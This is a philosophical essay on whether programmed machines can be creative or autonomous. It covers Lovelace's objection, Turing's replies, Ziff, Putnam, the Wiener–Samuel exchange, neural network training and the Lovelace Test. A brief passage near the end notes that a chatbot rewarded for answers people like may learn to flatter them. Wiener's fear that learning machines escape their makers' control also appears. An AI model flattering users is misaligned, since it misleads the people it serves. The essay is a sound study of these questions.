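# Can a programmed machine be creative or autonomous? The objection from programming and the reply from evolution

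## What is the argument that a programmed machine cannot create or choose?

The objection from programming is the claim that a machine cannot create or choose anything, because all it does comes from its program and so from its programmer. On this view, a computer that composes a tune is its programmer's instrument, much as a piano is the pianist's, and a computer that picks a chess move has decided nothing. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued over the claim for as long as there have been computers, but the claim is older. In 1843 Ada Lovelace, in *Notes by the Translator*, wrote of a calculating machine that had been designed but not built: "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything."

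### What Lovelace denied

The English inventor Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine as a general-purpose calculator. Punched cards, an idea he took from the Jacquard loom for weaving patterned silk, would determine which operations it carried out. Babbage lectured on the design in Turin in 1840, and Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer, published an account of the lectures in French two years later. Lovelace, a mathematician, translated it and added long notes, written in close collaboration with Babbage. Nobody built a full-scale engine, so her notes remain the fullest description of its more advanced capabilities, as *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes* points out.

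Her sentence about originating comes from a passage that warns readers against exaggerated hopes. She added that the engine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". She wrote that it can follow mathematical analysis but cannot anticipate "any analytical relations or truths".

Lovelace still thought the engine could produce something new. She said that nobody need have worked a formula out before the engine could solve it, so long as somebody knew the series of operations. In her example, the engine was to eliminate nine unknowns from a set of ten equations, and she calculated that three cards, used repeatedly, could do the work of 330. She also imagined people inventing mathematical laws arbitrarily and setting the engine to work on them, to get numbers "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she considered this little more than a philosophical amusement.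 And if someone could express the relations between musical notes in the right form, she thought the engine "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music".

So "originate" has to mean something narrower than "produce a result that nobody had before". Lovelace contrasted it with "follow". A person supplies the relations and the method, and the engine works out their consequences, which may be new to everyone. The engine cannot come up with the method itself. On this reading, her sentence is compatible with the engine making music that astonishes its hearers, provided that a human supplied the rules of harmony.

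Later defenders have relied on Lovelace's wording. Halpern, writing in The American Scholar, reads her sentence as making two claims: that a computer never goes beyond the instructions people are able to give it, and that it can carry out any instructions they are able to give. He thinks the second claim explains why computers keep performing feats that look like thought while critics like him continue to deny that they think. On his reading, each feat marks an advance in what people know how to order. This makes the objection very hard to refute by pointing to a new success, as people have tried to do since Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in 1950. It also makes the objection depend heavily on the phrase "know how to order". If someone sets a machine to learn checkers and later loses to it, whether she knows how to order the play that beat her depends on what a program is.

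### Four ways to program a checkers player

A program is a set of instructions that determines how a machine passes from one state to the next. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing made this idea exact by describing an imaginary machine that reads one symbol at a time from a tape. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, the machine's internal condition and the symbol in front of it together determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, moves one square along the tape, or changes its condition. A program for such a machine is in effect a table with a line for each pairing of condition and symbol.

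Turing also showed that a single machine of this kind can do what any of the others can, given the right program. Much of the objection's appeal comes from this. If one of two identical computers is playing checkers and the other is working out a payroll, they differ only in what a person loaded into them. Lovelace similarly described her engine as being in a "neutral or zero state" until it receives its cards.

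But "programmed" covers several quite different arrangements, and a machine that plays checkers (draughts, in Britain) shows how far apart they are.

The programmer might write down every possible position and the move the machine should make in it. This is feasible for ticktacktoe, which has only a few thousand positions. Checkers has far too many, but if somebody managed it, every good move the machine made would be one that a person had already thought of and entered. Its moves might still match an expert's. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, which defends the view that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour, holds that two systems could respond alike even though one is fully intelligent and the other is not intelligent at all.

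A more practical programmer writes general rules. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described how the simplest game-players of his day worked. The programmer picks some factors that matter in a position, such as pieces gained or lost and freedom of movement, and gives each a numerical weight. The machine scores the position *s* that each legal move would lead to,

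score(*s*) = *w*₁*f*₁(*s*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*s*) + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ(*s*),

where each *f* measures a factor and each *w* is its weight, and it plays the move with the highest score. Suppose a piece counts 5 and each move left open counts 1. A safe move that leaves three moves open scores 3. A move that loses a piece but leaves nine open scores 9 − 5 = 4, so the machine gives the piece away. The programmer may be startled to see it, though anyone can check the sum.

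In a learning machine, the weights change. Wiener's version stops playing from time to time, reviews the record of past games, and works out which weights would have corresponded best to the games won as opposed to those lost or drawn. It then plays on with the new weights. People chose the factors and wrote the learning procedure, but the weights came from the games. The neural networks behind present-day AI take this much further. People write the learning procedure and choose the training data, and training largely determines the rest of the behaviour.

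Finally, somebody could start from a crude player, copy it a hundred times with small random changes, hold a tournament, and repeat the process with the winners. This is an evolutionary algorithm, a procedure that repeatedly varies a population of candidates, scores them and keeps the better ones. The scoring rule, here the number of games won, is called the fitness function. A person writes the starting design, the rule for varying it and the fitness function, but not the player that emerges after a thousand rounds. If the variation also changes which factors the player considers, then no human may have chosen even the criteria it uses to evaluate a position.

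Lovelace's cards carried general rules, so three of them could replace 330. The closest she came to describing a machine that alters its own workings was her remark that the engine could change its processes when a specified contingency arose, but a person would still have to specify the contingency.

### Creating and choosing

Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, defined creativity as the ability to come up with things that are new, surprising and valuable. "New" can mean new to the maker or new to history. A schoolgirl who works out for herself why there is no largest prime number has an idea that is new to her, though it is about 2,300 years old. Similarly, a trap that a checkers machine finds unaided is new to the machine even if every expert knows it. If nobody has ever played the trap before, it is new in both senses.

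Boden's criteria apply to a product regardless of where it came from. If a computer prints a sonnet that is new, surprising and good, it remains so whoever deserves the credit. The objection from programming is compatible with this, because it concerns the word "ability" in the definition and whose ability produced the poem. Some philosophers settle part of this question by definition. They require a creative maker to be an agent, something that acts for purposes, so the sea is not creative when it shapes a coastline.

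"Autonomy" causes more confusion, because engineers and philosophers use it for different properties. Engineers usually mean operational autonomy, which is the ability to work for long periods without human direction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word in a similar way when it counts a machine as "autonomous" to the extent that it is self-actuated, so that an electronic calculator is more autonomous than an abacus. Philosophers mean self-government, which is acting on aims and reasons of one's own. From here on, "autonomy" means self-government unless preceded by "operational". Either can exist without the other. A thermostat can run for twenty years without anyone touching it, yet it has no aims of its own. A prisoner under constant watch can do very little undirected, but she may still know what she wants and why.

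Halpern's complaint about the debate over military robots is largely about this ambiguity. A designer can put so many layers of processing between what a weapon detects and what it does that nobody, including the designer, can foresee how it will act in a given case. Observers then start to think that the system is deciding. In Halpern's view, they have only seen a sequence of programmed steps running too fast for anyone to follow. One can accept that unpredictability and long unsupervised operation fall short of self-government without accepting his further claim that no machine could govern itself.

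### The argument in steps

With those terms in place, the objection looks like this:

1. Whatever a machine puts out follows from its program and its input.
2. A person wrote the program.
3. So whatever the machine puts out comes from that person.
4. A work is one's own creation, or a choice one's own choice, only if it begins with oneself in the right way.
5. So the machine creates nothing and chooses nothing.

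The opening premise was common by the 1960s. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, wrote in *Fortune* that a computer's conclusions are "the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it". The origin step is the inference from "a person wrote the program" to "what the program produces comes from that person". The source condition is the requirement in line 4.

The philosopher of mind Hilary Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, called one form of the origin step the phonograph-record argument. According to this argument, a robot plays behaviour as a record plays music, so when we laugh at a robot's joke we are really enjoying the human programmer's wit. Putnam set out the argument in order to reject it, because it leaves out robots that learn. It does accurately describe a machine whose behaviour is listed in its program, since a person wrote any joke that machine delivers.

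Even if a joke comes from the programmer, it may also begin with the machine, just as two people can write a song together. To reach the conclusion, the objector needs a further premise, either that a joke cannot originate with both or that the programmer's contribution leaves nothing for the machine to contribute.

The arguments about creating and choosing both rely on the origin step, but each requires the agent to be the source of something different. To create something, one has to be the source of whatever makes it new and valuable, such as a turn of phrase or an unexpected sacrifice in chess. Where the aim came from hardly matters, since a painter commissioned to make an altarpiece with a set subject and dimensions can still paint a highly creative one. To choose autonomously, one has to act on aims and reasons of one's own, but the choice need not be novel. Someone who has eaten the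 same breakfast every day for forty years because she likes it is still choosing it autonomously.

So a machine might meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose Wiener's learning player finds a winning line of play that no human had ever seen. Its programmer supplied the aim of winning but not the line. If anything originated with the machine, the line did, and a defender of machine creativity could base a case on that. A defender of machine autonomy would have to account for the aim, which came from the programmer.

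### Ziff on the feelings of robots

Paul Ziff, an American philosopher, extended the objection from works and choices to feelings in his short 1959 paper "The Feelings of Robots". He concluded that robots cannot literally feel tired, and he also denied that they could reason, borrow or apologise. The paper gives two arguments, and *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010), which defends Ziff's conclusion, reports both.

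One of Ziff's arguments is that what a robot does "will depend on the whim of the man who makes it". We could build a robot that acts exhausted after lifting a feather, or that cries out in pain at a caress, and nobody would take this behaviour as a sign of how the robot felt. Suppose instead that the maker has the robot groan only after lifting heavy loads. The groans now fit the circumstances, but only because the maker decided that they should, so they are no better as evidence of tiredness than groans over a feather. Any psychological truths here would be about the people who make robots.

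This applies the origin step to feelings. The word "whim" suits a machine whose reactions somebody has listed one by one, but a person who starts a learning procedure has less freedom. To get a machine that groans at feathers, she has to find training data that produces the groaning, and she may fail. Putnam considered an argument close to Ziff's, that a robot has no real character because someone could reprogram it tomorrow to behave in the opposite way. He answered that a brain operation might do the same to a human being, and that a robot with a human-like psychology could be reprogrammed only as far as a human being can.

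Ziff's other argument is that only living creatures can have feelings, and robots are "mechanisms, not organisms, not living creatures". He meant this as a point about language. He considered "The robot feels tired" a contradiction because "feels tired" applies only to living things and "robot" names something that is not alive. Putnam, who had heard a version of the argument from Ziff in conversation, spelled out the intermediate steps. We decide whether a thing is alive by its structure, not its behaviour. If a garden flower turned out to have gears and tiny furnaces inside, we would say "what a clever mechanism" rather than call it an unusual plant. A robot is entirely a mechanism, so it is not alive and therefore not conscious.

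Dictionaries give the linguistic claim some support. *Can Machines Think?* cites an Oxford English Dictionary definition that contrasts a machine with "a being having life, consciousness and will". But if "machine" simply means something without a will, then "no machine has a will" is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about any particular device, which might not count as a "machine" in this sense. Putnam made a similar reply. He imagined two artefacts that obey the same psychological laws and that the same designer has programmed to the same extent, one made of metal and the other of soft, protoplasm-like stuff. On Ziff's account, the soft one may be alive and conscious while the metal one is a mere machine. Putnam did not believe that the meaning of "alive" forces anyone to say so.

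His pair of artefacts also shows that Ziff's two arguments are independent. The soft android is as thoroughly programmed as the metal robot, yet it might pass the test of life. A metal mechanism that had formed without a designer would fail that test, even though it had no programmer whose whim it could obey. Okamoto (2018), in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, observes that Ziff's case does not depend on any particular technology, which helps to explain why decades of progress in robotics have not settled the question. J. J. C. Smart's early reply to Ziff relied on machines that make other machines. Learning and evolution bear directly on the argument from whim, but they hardly affect the argument from life unless someone is willing to call an evolved machine alive.

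*Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, however, connects the two by arguing that a living thing has needs and interests that arise from the kind of creature it is. When a welding robot on an assembly line repeatedly fails to join two badly placed parts, any frustrated intention belongs to the people who run the line, whereas a fly struggling to get free has an aim of its own. In this version, life matters because it supplies aims that nobody else put there, and that is a source condition for autonomy. The essay grants that an animal's abilities are the product of aeons of evolution but still counts the animal's wants as its own. A sceptic will ask why wants that come from a long process outside the animal can be its own, when aims that come from a designer cannot be the machine's.

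### Samuel's answer to Wiener

Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In a lecture to American scientists in Chicago in December 1959, which *Science* printed the following May, he criticized the belief that machines cannot be original because nothing can come out of them that nobody put in. He called this the attitude of the man in the street and thought it was false. He also thought it was dangerous, because people inferred from it that a machine must always remain under its maker's control.

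Wiener's evidence came from the checkers-playing machines of the day, which could learn to beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training. In doing so, he wrote, they escaped from that person's fully effective control. He admitted that a human being had fixed the set of factors the machines considered, and that they played the end game clumsily because most of them kept the same strategy when few pieces were left. But people who had played against them reported originality in their tactics and even in the weighting of their strategy. Wiener also conceded that people might in principle always come to understand what their machine had done, but he worried that they would understand it too late.

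Arthur Samuel replied that machines deserved no such credit, although he had himself written a celebrated checkers program that learned from experience. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote in *Science* that September, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces with cuts. He argued that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, barring the occasional malfunction, it puts out nothing that has not been put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these", which it reaches by rules that the programmer specified.

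Suppose a checkers machine, after many games, forms the subsidiary intention of fighting hard for the centre of the board. Samuel could admit that nobody told it to, but say that it does so because holding the centre helps it win, which is what the programmer wanted. This argument has real force against machine autonomy, because a machine can acquire any number of intermediate aims without having an ultimate aim of its own. It is much weaker against machine originality, because the programmer might not have known that the centre was worth fighting for. Samuel is right that nothing comes out which has not been put in if he means that the results follow from the rules and the games, but nobody put in the weights that the machine arrived at.

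Samuel ended by arguing that anyone who disagreed with him must either believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion and that "man's actions are as mechanical as the machine's". He evidently expected readers to reject both. Wiener was already close to the second view, at least about the mechanism. His 1960 article calls the brain a self-organising system that depends on its capacity "to modify itself into a new machine". The two men never agreed. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel later commented on an earlier Wiener paper, which he found level-headed on the whole, unlike the 1960 article, and wrote of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

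### What would make the premises true

The output of any digital computer in working order follows from its program and input, as long as "input" includes everything that reaches the machine, such as the opponent's moves, the record of past games, and random numbers if the program calls for them. But if the output depends on all of this, the programmer deserves only part of the credit. Lovelace recognized that her cards fix the operations, and she insisted that they produce no definite numerical result until somebody supplies the data. An objector who credits the whole output to the programmer has to explain why the input deserves none of the credit.

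The premise that a person wrote the program is true when the program is a list of moves or a set of general rules. In a learning machine, "the program" can mean the learning procedure, which a person wrote, or the trained player, including its weights, which nobody wrote. Both uses are fair, since the weights help determine how the machine passes from one state to the next. But the argument works only if the word keeps the same meaning throughout. If it means the learning procedure, then the thousands of training games count as input, and the objector must explain what they contributed. If it means the trained player, the premise is false. The same difficulty arises with an evolved player and with a successor, a machine designed wholly or partly by an earlier machine.

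The origin step depends on what "comes from" means. A programmer's work is among the causes of what the machine does, but a teacher's work is also among the causes of a pupil's essay, and we do not conclude that the teacher wrote it. An output might instead come from the programmer in the sense that she had it in mind beforehand. That would make it hers, but it is false even of a machine with two factors and two weights. The objector needs a claim between these two, that whatever makes the output new and valuable, or gives it its purpose, traces back only to the programmer. This is true of the machine with a listed move for every position, but someone has to show that it is true of the other checkers players.

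Halpern tries to show by analogy that a machine's intelligent output comes from its programmers. He thinks people who infer that the intelligence began in the computer are like children who suppose that food originates in the supermarket. The analogy is a good reason not to credit machines hastily, but a weaker reason to credit programmers, because the people who built the supermarket did not grow the food either. When a machine has learned from millions of games or sentences, the analogy is at least as good a reason to credit the people who played or wrote them. Halpern also accepts that a robot may do something its programmer never intended and would be horrified by. Such an act comes from the programmer only in the sense that the programmer caused it, and a teacher causes a student's acts in that sense too.

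The source condition has to be one that people can meet, or else it shows only that nobody creates or chooses anything. If a choice is one's own only when nothing outside oneself caused it, then people who were raised by parents and speak a language they did not invent fail the condition, unless the human will stands outside the ordinary run of causes. Samuel's dilemma suggests that he thought it did. Someone who disagrees with him can require only that the work or the choice pass through one's own understanding, judgement and aims. People meet this weaker condition. Whether a given machine meets it depends on whether it has any understanding, judgement or aims, and the fact that it runs a program does not settle whether it does. For creating, the condition can be fairly loose, since artists get their training and genre, and often their commissions, from other people. For choosing, it has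 to specify when an aim counts as one's own, and an aim that somebody else deliberately installed seems, at least at first sight, unlikely to count.

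## Do surprise and learning answer the objection?

Alan Turing answered Lovelace by arguing that machines do surprise people and that a machine could learn things nobody had told it. People still use both replies, though the one about learning is much stronger.

### Turing on surprise

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) listed Lovelace's remark among nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine. He thought the evidence available to her gave her no reason to believe the Analytical Engine could originate anything, but this did not show that it could not.

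One version of the objection says that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied by asking who can be certain that his own original work did not come from what his teachers taught him, or from following well-known general principles. He thought a better version was that a machine can never take us by surprise, and he answered it from experience. Machines surprised him because he would calculate in a hurry, assume that the voltage at one point was the same as at another, and forget the assumption before he saw the machine do something else.

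Turing expected his critic to say that such surprises come from a creative mental act on Turing's part and reflect no credit on the machine. He replied that being surprised takes just as much of a creative act when the cause is a person or a book. That seems right, and it means that the onlooker's creative act does not rule out a contribution from the machine, but it does not show that the machine made one. The voltage is a poor example, since the person made the mistake and the circuit behaved as it always had.

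Turing suggested that people believe machines cannot surprise us because they assume that when a fact enters a mind, all its consequences enter with it. They then see no merit in "the mere working out of consequences". The assumption is plainly false, since a child can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon without finding out whether White can force a win.

Turing returned to Lovelace in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. He agreed that her remark described how people then used computers. A mathematician planned the whole calculation in advance, like a military operation, and was happier the less doubt there was about the outcome. A machine used this way originates nothing. But Turing thought people could use computers in other ways, to which her remark would not apply.

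Lovelace wrote that the engine can do whatever we know how to order it to perform, and readers tend to take this as "can *only* do". Turing granted that a working machine does only what we order, but denied that we must know what our orders will lead to. Someone can grow a plant from a seed without understanding germination. So "know how to order" covers both knowing which order to give and knowing what will come of it, and a programmer can have one without the other. If a program did something interesting that we had not anticipated, Turing said, he would be inclined to say that the machine "had originated something".

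### A surprising sequence

That criterion is too generous, as an example from arithmetic shows. The Collatz rule, named after the German mathematician Lothar Collatz, halves a whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. It repeats this with each result until it reaches 1. From 26 it gives 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1, which is ten steps with a peak of 40. From 28 it takes 18 steps and peaks at 52. From 27 it takes 111 steps and peaks at 9,232, at step 77.

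Nobody guesses this from looking at the rule, and many people find it interesting. Yet nobody credits the few lines of code that print the sequence with creativity. Turing's wording implies that the machine has originated something, but it also implies that a pocket calculator does so whenever it multiplies two long numbers.

Once someone has worked through the 111 steps by hand, the printout no longer surprises her, although the machine does exactly what it did before. Surprise depends on the gap between what an observer expected and what happened, so it varies with how much she knows and how far she has calculated. Turing gave another example in reply to a different objection. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict a new one. Turing could work out the replies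 because he had the program, but they would baffle a stranger indefinitely.

We can't tell from an onlooker's surprise how a machine reached its result, or whether the process responded to how good the result was. The Collatz program would have run the same way if 27 had produced a dull sequence. A composer who tries a chord, dislikes it and tries another is responding to how the chord sounds, and a machine might do that too.

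The Collatz example may seem to vindicate Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine which has not been put in. There is an exact version of that claim. Algorithmic information theory measures the information in a string of symbols *y* by the length of the shortest program that prints it, written *K*(*y*). If a program *p* turns an input *x* into *y*, then

*K*(*y*) ≤ length of *p* + length of *x* + a small overhead.

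By this measure, the whole sequence from 27 contains hardly more information than the rule and the number 27. Likewise, a complete table of perfect play at checkers contains hardly more than the rules of checkers, because a short program could compute the table given enough time. The proof of a theorem contains hardly more than the axioms, the statement of the theorem and an instruction to search. So Samuel's claim is true in this sense, but so is the claim that a mathematician who proves a new theorem from old axioms has added almost nothing. If we think she has added a great deal, we are giving her credit for working out consequences.

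In *Computing machinery, surprises and originality*, Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics, thinks Turing was wrong to translate "originate" into "surprise". She separates trivial surprises, such as Turing's voltages, from those that make us question how we understand ourselves or the world. She says even the deeper kind is a bad guide to originality, because both rainbows and artworks cause it. Move 37 by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, forced experts to rethink the game. Delacroix calls the move "generative" but not original. In her view, it needed only the kind of independence a pupil has after mastering long division, whereas originality requires the ability to interpret a set of expectations and make them one's own.

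She is right that surprise and originality do not always occur together, but long division is an odd comparison because a teacher can write down its steps for the pupil. AlphaGo learned to evaluate positions through training, so nobody had written down for it the considerations that favoured move 37.

### The child machine

Turing's reply from learning began as a way to reduce the work of programming. He guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to hold its own in a typed conversation. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they discarded nothing. An adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so he proposed a quicker method, which was to program a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new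 notebook, with little mechanism and plenty of blank sheets.

Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing compared this process with evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would cure it, rather than wait for a chance mutation. But the objector can reply that an intelligent person is still doing the selecting. In later evolutionary algorithms, a fitness function does much of the selecting instead.

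Turing suggested educating the machine with rewards and punishments. It would become less likely to repeat whatever it had done just before a punishment and more likely to repeat what had led to a reward. But he recognized that if a teacher can communicate in no other way, the pupil cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover the text of a long poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. So the machine would also need a language in which the teacher could give it orders. Turing had taught one simple child machine a few things himself, but he admitted that his method was too unorthodox for this to count as a real success.

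A learning machine seems to involve a contradiction, because its rules are supposed to state completely how it will react, whatever happens to it, yet learning changes them. Turing answered that the rules that change are of a lesser kind than the rules that don't. He suggested a parallel with the United States Constitution, which stays in force while Congress passes and repeals laws under it. Similarly, Wiener's checkers player adjusts its weights by a procedure that stays the same.

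Turing noted that a learning machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although the teacher may be able to predict some of its behaviour. In an ordinary calculation, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing thought that, once one considered teaching, it seemed strange to say that machines can do only what we know how to order them to do. In another talk from about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) attacked the related claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you" and again held that an intelligent machine would have to learn from experience.

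The reply from learning is better than the reply from surprise because it concerns the machine rather than the audience. A machine that learns acquires rules that no programmer wrote. Whether that is enough to answer the objection depends on how much those rules contribute to what the machine does, and the first good evidence on this came from checkers.

### A program that outplayed its author

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which ran on IBM computers in the 1950s, scored positions by adding up weighted factors in the way already described, but it learned during the game rather than at the end. It scored the current position, then looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and worked backwards to what the current position should be worth if both sides chose well. When the two scores differed, it adjusted its weights to bring the first closer to the second. It practised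 against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed, and when the learner proved stronger, its weights replaced the copy's. Samuel supplied the rules, the procedure and a list of factors that might matter, but not the weights, or even whether a given factor was good or bad to have.

Programs like this could, as Wiener reported, learn to beat the people who wrote them. Even if the author could not have played that well herself, her loss does not by itself show that the winning play came from somewhere else. A calculator outdoes its designer at multiplication just by being faster. A checkers program might likewise beat its author by looking further ahead, using only her own ideas about which positions are good.

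One could separate the two explanations by experiment. Two copies of the program that look equally far ahead would play a few hundred games, one using the author's best guess at the weights and the other using the weights it learned. If the copy with the learned weights wins clearly more often, its advantage must come from practice, because both copies have the same speed and the other copy already has the author's judgement of positions. Samuel could still say, correctly, that the practice followed his procedure. But the procedure was a way of finding out what makes a position good, and he would have had little need for it if he had already known.

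### Putnam's reply to the phonograph-record argument

Hilary Putnam made a similar point in reply to the phonograph-record argument, which credits a robot's jokes to its programmer. He agreed that a robot would be uninteresting if its brain were a library of routines that the programmer had imagined in full detail. He then described a robot that starts out as helpless as a newborn, acquires our culture by growing up among people, and one day invents a joke. Putnam wrote that the programmer invented "a system which could one day produce new jokes", not the joke itself.

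The programmer of such a robot might know every psychological law it obeys and still not know what it will do. Putnam said that a psychologist could likewise know all the laws of human psychology and be little better than anyone else at predicting how people behave in real life.

Putnam's reply succeeds against the claim that *every* programmed machine is a phonograph, since one conceivable exception is enough. But he stipulates that his robot has the same psychology as a human being, so it has whatever in us responds to the absurd. A real joke program may be much closer to a phonograph. Suppose an author writes the frame of a pun with two gaps and has a computer fill them from a dictionary of words that sound alike. The computer will print thousands of puns that she never thought of. She invented a system that produces new jokes, as Putnam says, yet most of the wit is in the frame she wrote.

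Many cases fall between this program and Putnam's robot, and they differ in how much of what makes the joke funny was there before the machine learned anything. The author deserves most of the credit for the joke if the machine began with the frame, but very little if it began with a way of learning from people's conversation, although she would then deserve credit for a remarkable invention.

Putnam also noticed that the phonograph-record argument and similar arguments prove too much. They assume that robots are artefacts whose makers chose their behaviour in advance. As far as we know, people are not such artefacts, but that is a discovery about our history rather than our minds. A robot that learns need not have had all its behaviour chosen in advance either.

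### How training sets a network's weights

Samuel's program had at most a few dozen weights, each attached to a factor that a person had named. A modern neural network can have many billions, most of them unnamed. The network is in effect a very long formula. A language model takes in numbers that represent the text so far. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and passes the results through simple functions, and the last layer outputs numbers that represent a guess at the next word or part of a word.

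At first the weights are random and the guesses are useless. The training procedure compares each guess with the word that actually came next and calculates a number, the loss *L*, that is larger the worse the guess. It then works out for every weight *w* whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much, and moves the weight in the helpful direction:

new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (rate at which *L* changes with *w*),

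where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step.

A network with a single weight shows how this works. Let its output be *w* times its input, and train it on one example, where an input of 2 should give 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2. The loss is the squared error, (2 − 6)² = 16, and its rate of change with respect to *w* is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. With *η* = 0.1, the weight moves to 1 + 1.6 = 2.6, and the output improves to 5.2. Another step takes the weight to 2.92. The weight is approaching 3, although nobody entered that value.

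An objector can fairly say that the 3 was implicit in the example, and that anyone could have found it by dividing 6 by 2. But a full-sized network is trained on trillions of words, and no one can work out its weights by hand. The weights still follow from the data, the procedure and the random starting point, just as the table of perfect checkers follows from the rules. Yet people had to run the training to find out what the weights would be, and even with all the weights available, they can only partly say what the network has learned.

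People still fix a good deal:

- the architecture, which is the number of layers, the way they connect and the operations they perform;
- the objective, which determines what counts as a bad guess or a good answer;
- the data, which may be text, images, records of games or problems to practise on.

Developers also choose the step size for training and decide when to stop. After a language model has learned to predict text, they usually train it further by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly, or that pass automatic checks.

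None of these decisions specifies what the model should say when someone asks why her tomatoes are splitting. In an ordinary program, a programmer who dislikes an answer can find the line responsible and change it. A network usually has no such line, so the developers have to provide different examples or rewards, train again, and check whether the behaviour changed as they hoped and whether anything else changed. Turing's comparison with teaching describes this quite well, except that developers can restore an earlier version of a network, while a teacher can't return a pupil to an earlier state.

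### Does the origin step survive?

If the origin step still works for a trained network, it has to work through the things that people fix.

The architecture is unlikely to explain what makes a particular output good. The same architecture learns to write Welsh when trained on Welsh and to predict chess moves when trained on records of chess games, so what makes a particular line of Welsh good cannot be something it shares with a chess move.

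The training data are a far better candidate for the source of a language model's turns of phrase, which draw heavily on what people have written. But most of the people who wrote that text did not write the program, so the objector has to change the claim from "it all comes from the programmer" to "it all comes from human beings". That is a serious objection, but it has little to do with programming, and it seems to apply to novelists too, since they also learn from other people's books. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, calls Turing's reply about surprise "a bit quick", but she agrees with him on this point. She thinks it is a mistake to suppose that autonomy requires an unprecedented beginning, since people form their norms out of earlier norms. Anyone who credits the novelist but not the machine has to say what the novelist does with what she has read that the machine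 does not. Perhaps she judges it against her own experience of life. If so, the machine falls short because it lacks such experience, and it would fall short in the same way if nobody had programmed it.

The revised objection also fails for a machine that generates its own data. Samuel's program did this when it played against a copy of itself, because no human had played those games.

The origin step is strongest when applied to the objective. People decided that the checkers program should try to win and that the chatbot should please its users, so if a choice must flow from one's own aims, the machine's choices seem to trace back to the programmer. But this inference is not conclusive, because training keeps whatever weights scored well rather than copying the objective into the machine. A chatbot rewarded for answers people like may learn to flatter them, even though its developers never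 wanted that. The flattery is not the developers' aim, but that does not make it the chatbot's own aim either, since a machine can produce an unintended result without having aims, as a printing press does when it produces a misprint.

So learning breaks the origin step for what is new in a machine's output, and only loosens it for the purposes the output serves.

### The Lovelace Test

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that Turing's replies miss what Lovelace meant. In 2001, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed a direct test for origination in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. A machine passes the Turing test if people cannot tell it from a human in typed conversation, and they objected that this had encouraged programmers to build systems that trick the judges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, they also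 called Turing's point about surprise "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, since computers mostly surprise us when we have been careless or a component has failed.

Under their test, a machine that somebody has designed passes if and only if:

1. it produces some output;
2. it does so by processes that it can repeat, and not through a hardware fluke;
3. its designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output.

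A popular account in Vice adds that the output must be something the machine was not engineered to produce. The requirement that the process be repeatable rules out the failed component. The requirement that the designer be unable to explain the output rules out the Collatz program, because anyone can go through its steps. Robert Marks, an engineer who defends the test, accepts in *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test* that programs often give unanticipated results. He asks whether the programmer is unable to explain them even in hindsight.

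The usual complaint about the original Lovelace Test is that no machine could pass it. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the argument that anyone with the resources to build the machine could also, given time, explain what it did. Learning would not help, because the designer could work out what data would lead to the output.

The strength of this complaint depends on what counts as explaining. If tracing the steps is enough, the designer of any digital computer can in principle explain everything it does, so no digital computer could pass and the test only restates the objection from programming. If the designer must say, in terms she can follow, why the machine produced this output and not another, then large neural networks pass the test every day, often with mistakes that nobody would call creative. Neither reading picks out creativity.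 It is also unclear why being inexplicable should matter, since Mozart would be no less of a composer if neuroscientists one day explained in full how he wrote his operas.

Selmer Bringsjord was interviewed in Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), on a site that asks its readers to support work on "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". He considered the reply that neural networks already pass because their designers cannot explain them. He conceded that they are black boxes and meet that condition, but he still refused to pass AlphaGo because, he said, Go is an easy game in principle. We can define perfect play, and a simple algorithm would find it given enough time and energy. He said much the same about cars that learn to stay in their lane. He argued that a novel is different because we have no algorithm for the sentences of a writer like Flannery O'Connor. If a machine wrote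 the right sort of novel, and he could verify that nobody had stored it or its passages in advance, he said that would be "something worth writing home about".

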